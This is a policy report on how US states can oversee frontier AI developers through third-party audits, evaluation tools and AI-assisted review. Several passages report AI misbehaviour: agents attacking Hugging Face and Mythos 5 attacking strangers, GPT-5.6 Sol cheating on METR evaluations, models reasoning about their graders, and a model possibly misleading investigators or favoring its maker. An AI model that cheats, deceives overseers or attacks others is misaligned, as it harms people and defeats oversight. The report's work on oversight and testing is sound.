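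A compulsory audit of whether developers follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that New York's law creates this incentive by penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks. Illinois strengthens the incentive by adding an auditor who looks for breaches. The emergency agency could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, as NYU Stern suggests, but only lawmakers could set a minimum standard for the frameworks themselves.

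### Accounting firms and specialist evaluators

The most likely auditors are the large accounting firms, such as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and the small research groups that test AI models, according to AI Directory.

Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. They have enough staff to audit several developers at once, and professional bodies can discipline them. But few of their employees have evaluated a frontier model. The Illinois act allows them to hire specialists on contract, but the partner who signs the report may be unable to tell whether the specialists' work is sound.

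Some of these firms also do business with the developers. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to other companies, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to its roughly 470,000 employees. The Illinois act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether either deal would disqualify the firm.

The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on every audit, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts. Auditors do face that risk, but it did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

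Specialist evaluators understand the models, but they are few and mostly have no experience of formal audits. Anthropic alone has given six METR staff extensive internal access. At that rate, five developers would need thirty such people. METR did its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 unpaid, and an organization like it would lose some independence if it relied on developers' audit fees.

The field is small enough that auditors, developers and officials will often be former colleagues. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists where its contributors now work. One of the thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The move to the emergency office is good for the state, but it also shows how hard it would be to find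 an experienced auditor with no ties to anyone involved.

The best arrangement available in 2028 is probably for an accounting firm and a specialist group to work together, each signing off on the part it understands. The act neither requires nor forbids this. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins. This is sensible preparation, but a developer could also use trials to find the most lenient firm.

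### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Neither makes frontier developers undergo an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may audit an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a firm must describe its methods and list any certifications, but it does not have to pass a test. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. A firm cannot audit its own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past year. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with that company for a year after the audit, but the final version only requires them to wait until they have finished it.

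AB 1405 improves on the Illinois act by requiring auditors to describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead, and if one breaks the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

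The other law, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This mix could work rather like the advisory panels of the old Office of Technology Assessment, with rivals able to challenge each other's claims. Companies do not have to use a designated organization, and those that do may pay it. They might volunteer anyway, because a court may consider an audit when hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm.

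A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813 that would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Lawmakers removed the commission and the standards on August 24. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the change but still called the bill premature. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

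California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins. Illinois officials could use them, at no cost to Illinois, to judge whether a developer has hired a competent firm. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

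### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these laws stops companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, team members need relevant science or engineering degrees, no firm may audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that files a false report can lose its certification. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably skipping measurements before the experiment. Plants and auditors said at the time that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but doing the work properly at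 a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the study for the new rules and assigned each one an auditor at random. They paid these auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, compared with the average of about 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.

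Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the results, giving air and water equal weight. A negative score meant that the auditor had made the plant look cleaner than it was. In the second year the score affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

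Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, in which the plant did not hire the auditor, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each.

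The plants also responded, reducing average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for large violations.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The most important difference with AI is that anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a plant's pollution, while two honest auditors could read the same files and disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied".

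| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, but not according to results |
| Repeat checks | Very few | 20% of readings | None required |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |
| State certification | Yes | Yes | No |

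Illinois has none of the four features of the Gujarat experiment. Its ban on paying for results does part of what the fixed fee did, but a developer unhappy with one year's audit can hire another firm the next year. The trade groups' main complaint, that nobody certifies AI auditors, also seems less important given that Gujarat's auditors were certified and still often wrong.

AI auditors may well be more honest than Gujarat's pollution auditors were. The public can read the redacted reports, and Illinois protects employees who tell the state that their company has broken the law. A large accounting firm also has more to lose than a small pollution auditor. But the Illinois act penalizes only the developer, so an auditor that wrote a careless report would risk little beyond its reputation.

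Illinois could fairly easily copy the most important feature, which is that the developer does not choose or pay its own auditor. The emergency agency will already charge large developers a fee to cover its costs, and lawmakers could let it use that money to pay auditors it chooses. Random assignment would matter less with only a few qualified firms, as long as the developer did not make the choice. Repeat checks would be harder, because a second specialist would need access to the same confidential files. The agency could start by rechecking plain facts, such as whether a promised test took place before a model's release.

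### What an official needs to know

Gujarat's regulator thought the old audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry tried and failed to end the audits in court, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. The Illinois act could lead to the same neglect, because it requires the state to review incident reports but not audit reports.

An official reviewing an outside audit has to start with the company's framework, because the audit only measures the company against its own promises. If a promise is too vague to break, a finding of compliance means nothing. Checking the framework for vague promises takes patience more than technical training.

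To tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, the official also has to know to ask how the auditor chose what to examine. Suppose a developer promises a safety review of every significant change to its models, makes 200 changes in a year and skips the review for ten of them. An auditor who examines 25 changes at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all ten. If the auditor examines 60, the chance is below 3%. Neither figure applies if the developer picked the changes for the auditor to examine.

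Interpreting some audit findings requires experience testing models. For example, an audit might note that a company ran its biological weapons test on an earlier version of the model it released. A generalist could mistake this for a paperwork problem, while an engineer would ask how much training the model received between the test and the release, because further training can change what a model is able to do.

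An agency that relies on outside audits still needs some technical skill of its own, but far less than it would need to do the audits itself. Reviewing five audit reports a year, at 40 hours each, would take one full-time employee about five weeks.

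## Shared laboratories, universities and AI tools

A state office with one or two technical employees can get much of the technical capacity it lacks from outside. Another government may publish test results, a university may lend a researcher, and an AI model can read a 60-page risk report in minutes. The office still needs some skill to use this help, and it comes to depend on the providers.

| Source of help | What it supplies | Main cost | Skill the office still needs | Whom the office depends on |
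|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | Published test results and free software | Staff time | Judging whether a result applies to the model in question | A national government whose priorities may change |
| Other states | Second readings of the same documents | Staff time and secure systems | Enough knowledge to disagree with a colleague | The states with the best staff |
| Universities | Researchers and computers | A contract or part of a salary | Choosing the question and noticing conflicts of interest | Academics who may later join a developer |
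| Free testing software | Ready-made tests | Often under $100 for a short test | Programming and basic statistics | The developer, which runs the model |
| AI models | Fast reading, comparison and coding | A few dollars for a document, far more for an investigation | Catching the model's mistakes | The model's developer, unless the office runs the model itself |

### Sharing between governments

National institutes help states mainly by publishing their work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent twelve weeks with Anthropic finding out why Mythos 5 had attacked strangers, and any state official can read the result for free. However, states have no say in which models the institute tests. CAISI, the federal testing center, is the obvious partner for an American state, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of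 frontier AI.

If the federal government sets standards, the three states with frontier AI laws can use them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state may designate federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow those rules, and breaking them would violate state law. This option covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and outside audits, so Illinois could hand over much of its oversight with a few decisions. Someone in the Illinois agency would first need the technical knowledge to judge whether the federal rules were equivalent.

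States could help each other sooner, because their laws require similar documents. Under the earlier hours budget, reading five developers' safety frameworks and fifteen model reports takes one state 500 hours a year, so three states that each read everything would spend 1,500 hours. If they divided the documents so that two states read each one, the total would fall to 1,000 hours. The documents are public, so the states could start with a shared folder and a monthly call. None of the three appears to have announced such an arrangement.

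Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential, which makes them harder to share. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would suit New York, whose AI office is part of its financial regulator. Sharing the reports would also make it riskier for a developer to give two states different accounts of the same incident. But every state that received the reports would have to keep them secret under its own public-records law, and a single leak would give developers a reason to put less in them.

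The European Union already pools experts on a larger scale. Its scientific panel has 60 members, of whom at most three can come from any one country, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A small country therefore benefits from dozens of specialists it could not have recruited itself. American states would have to agree on who appoints such a panel and who pays for it.

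### Universities

California has relied on academics for most of its outside advice on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the governor's expert group, has 23 named authors, and the university scholars among them worked on it in a personal capacity. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended much tougher rules, including safety standards set by the state, compulsory outside testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Three of the four experts who advised on those recommendations are academics (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

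Such reports help lawmakers choose rules, but an office that has to read new company documents every quarter needs the same person to return each time. If a university researcher costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, borrowing her for one day a week would cost about $60,000 and provide 320 hours a year. The four technically trained volunteers in the hours budget together provide 288.

A contract works better for a single large test. The state would have to get the researchers access to the developer's model, as California did with voting machines for its 2007 review. It would also need someone who could write a precise question. Before the work starts, it should settle who may publish the results.

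Academics are not always independent of AI companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of California's expert group, as now working at Anthropic. He moved there after the group had finished its work, and the move gives no reason to doubt the group's advice. Such a move would matter more if a professor had spent two years reading confidential incident reports and then joined one of the companies that wrote them. A state can require a gap of some months between the two jobs, though a strict rule might put off the people the state most wants to recruit.

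### CalCompute

SB 53 also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI. Lawfare described its purpose as giving startups, academics and nonprofits access to computing power that only a few companies can afford. The law asked only for a plan for the cluster, due from a 14-member consortium by January 1, 2027.

The secretary of the Government Operations Agency was to choose eight members from research institutions and technical fields, and legislative leaders were to choose three union representatives and three people from public-interest and similar groups. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, also lists seven subjects the plan must cover, including the cost, who would run the cluster and who could use it. Members would be reimbursed for expenses but not paid. The agency's $2.5 million estimate was for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff,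 and the Assembly Committee on Appropriations put members' expenses at no more than the low tens of thousands of dollars. The unpaid experts would therefore mostly have guided and approved work done by paid staff and contractors.

The legislature had made all this conditional on funding, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. A community group that had been working with the agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). In August, California's online list of reports owed to the legislature still showed no filing for the plan (*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*). On December 1, the consortium was still preparing its report, which its director, Daniel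 Romo, expected by January 1.

To their credit, the volunteers have kept the project going without state money. But they chose themselves, so they may lack the balance of experts, unions and public-interest groups that lawmakers wanted. The legislature could also reasonably treat their report as advice from an outside group and still ask for the plan it ordered.

The Government Operations Agency now wants independent researchers to use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems. It proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations, the auditors California will designate under SB 813. Hiring one is voluntary, so the surcharge might raise very little unless lawmakers also require outside testing, as the agency recommends.

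If five developers each paid $2 million a year in fees, a 10% surcharge would raise $1 million. That would rent about 38 advanced AI chips around the clock, at an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip. Researchers could do a lot with those chips, but renting them would not provide access to closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, runs on computers that OpenAI or its cloud partners control, and researchers could not load it onto a public cluster without the company's consent. CalCompute would be most useful for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

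Some universities are setting up their own AI data centers instead of waiting for the state. Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that some colleges are also building alternatives to ChatGPT while still working with commercial providers. An AI office might be able to borrow time at one of these data centers long before CalCompute exists.

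### A test that two people could run

AISI gives away Inspect, software for running evaluations. A test in Inspect consists of a set of prompts, a procedure for giving them to a model and a method of scoring the answers. The same test can run on models from different companies, and Inspect records every exchange so that someone else can check the scoring.

If a developer says its new model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones, two employees of an oversight body could check this with a free set of 450 prompts described in Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*. Some of the prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The others sound similar but are dangerous.

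The pair would open an ordinary customer account, try twenty prompts to check that the answers came back complete, and then run the whole set three times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives a price of $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produces. At that price, the 1,350 answers would cost about $42 if each prompt had 100 tokens and each answer 600. A model that reasoned at length before each answer would cost several times as much.

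Each employee would then label the same full run by hand, marking every answer as a refusal, a partial refusal or a full answer. At a minute per answer, this would take each of them seven and a half hours. They would compare labels, settle their disagreements, and have an AI model label all three runs. Comparing its labels with their own on the hand-labeled run would show how far they could trust it on the other two. If they repeated the test on the developer's previous model, they could see whether the new one was worse. The whole job should fit into a week.

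A larger test, Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, might suit a regulator better because its 7,723 prompts are based on risks named in government regulations and company policies. But labeling one run by hand would take each person about 129 hours, so the pair would have to check a sample and rely on an AI model for the rest.

A good score on either test means little. Stanford AIMS classes both as saturated, which means that the best models score too high for the results to separate them. XSTest has about 200 dangerous prompts, and a model that failed on 1.5% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 200. People who want dangerous help also reword their requests until something works, and XSTest doesn't test for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.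 It also discusses models that reason about how someone will grade them.

An ordinary customer usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, and its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. Two state employees who accepted every apparent success could have greatly overestimated what the model could do.

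The developer also controls the customer account, and its security staff may mistake a test of dangerous prompts for abuse and close the account. A state that buys AI services could ask for written permission to test them. In June 2026 California negotiated a 50% discount on Anthropic's Claude for its agencies, as StateScoop reported, and permission to run safety tests would probably have been a smaller concession for Anthropic than the discount.

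### AI models as staff

AI models are most useful to a small office for routine comparisons that staff don't have time to make. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first archived copy of its announcement listed the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. A copy from three hours later listed it as 2%, Fortune (2026) reported, and lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it meant the changes to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. A simple program could save every developer's safety pages each hour, and an AI model could pick out the changes worth an official's attention.

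An AI model can also check official statements against public information. A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated systems used by state agencies. The department polled agencies in two emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, easily found apparent counterexamples, including software that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud. The department may have read "high-risk" very narrowly, but an AI model with web search would probably have found these examples in minutes. The same department must now advise lawmakers on whether SB 53's definitions still fit the technology.

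Investigations are far more expensive. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to TNW, the work covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, took six days instead of the planned two, and used roughly $400,000 in credits. That sum is about two thirds of what California's governor proposed per year for the emergency office's entire role under SB 53. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

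Models are much weaker at judging whether safety work is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experts would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring those for each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

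The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the expert's preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, and every other model's score was close enough to 50% that it could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those other models despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on such tests evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about safety research.

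The TASTE scores may understate what models and people can do. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and noted that the models apparently could not search the web. Choosing a research proposal also differs from judging a developer's risk report, which contains test results and specific promises. But both tasks involve deciding which safety evidence matters, and an office should not leave that decision to a model that scores barely above chance on proposals.

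In the study, swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, so an office that still uses a model to compare two documents should ask twice, in both orders. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it came with. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they tested only 18 pairs. A model may likewise overrate a safety framework because it covers every required subject.

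The human researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments they were strongly confident in. Two officials who read the same risk report should probably write down their views separately, discuss them, and say how sure they are before either one writes to the company.

### Reviewing a developer with its own model

In METR's Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model that did the reading came from the same family as the agents that had carried out the attack. According to TNW, the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled them. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described the field as "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

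A state could easily end up in the same position. California's agencies can get Claude at half price, so it may be the most convenient tool for an official who has to read an Anthropic report. Claude's training might make its assessments of Anthropic more lenient, without anyone at the company intending it. Depending on the contract, Anthropic might also be able to see which passages the official asked about.

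Using a competitor's model keeps a company's own model from reviewing its incident report, but it also sends that confidential report to a rival's computers. The contract would have to forbid the rival from keeping or reading it. For public documents, the office can run models from two or three companies and have a person check wherever the outputs differ.

An office can also test a model for favoritism toward its maker. It could plant errors such as a changed threshold or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results, putting 50 in copies of the maker's documents and 50 similar ones in copies of other companies' documents. If the model found 45 of the errors in the other companies' documents but only 35 in its maker's, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test would also give the office a badly needed estimate of how often the model misses problems. But a model trying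 to protect its maker might recognize the test and report the planted errors while leaving out real ones.

An office can run an open-weight model on its own or a university's computers, so that confidential files stay in the building and no company can change the model halfway through a review. Renting sixteen advanced chips for 40 hours a month, at $3 per chip per hour, would cost about $1,900 a month. Someone would have to set up and secure the system, which an engineer on loan from a university could reasonably do.

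For some tasks, an open-weight model may be only slightly worse than a closed one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored near chance in Baig and colleagues' test, but so did nearly all the closed models. This is weak evidence about reading filings, where a closed model may still be noticeably better. An office could use the planted errors to check.

The developer of an open-weight model may also be subject to the state's law or compete with companies that are. Training could have left biases in the model that nobody can find by inspecting its weights. For a confidential file, an open-weight model is still the safer choice, provided that an employee reads the original passage behind every problem it flags and a random sample of the passages it does not flag.
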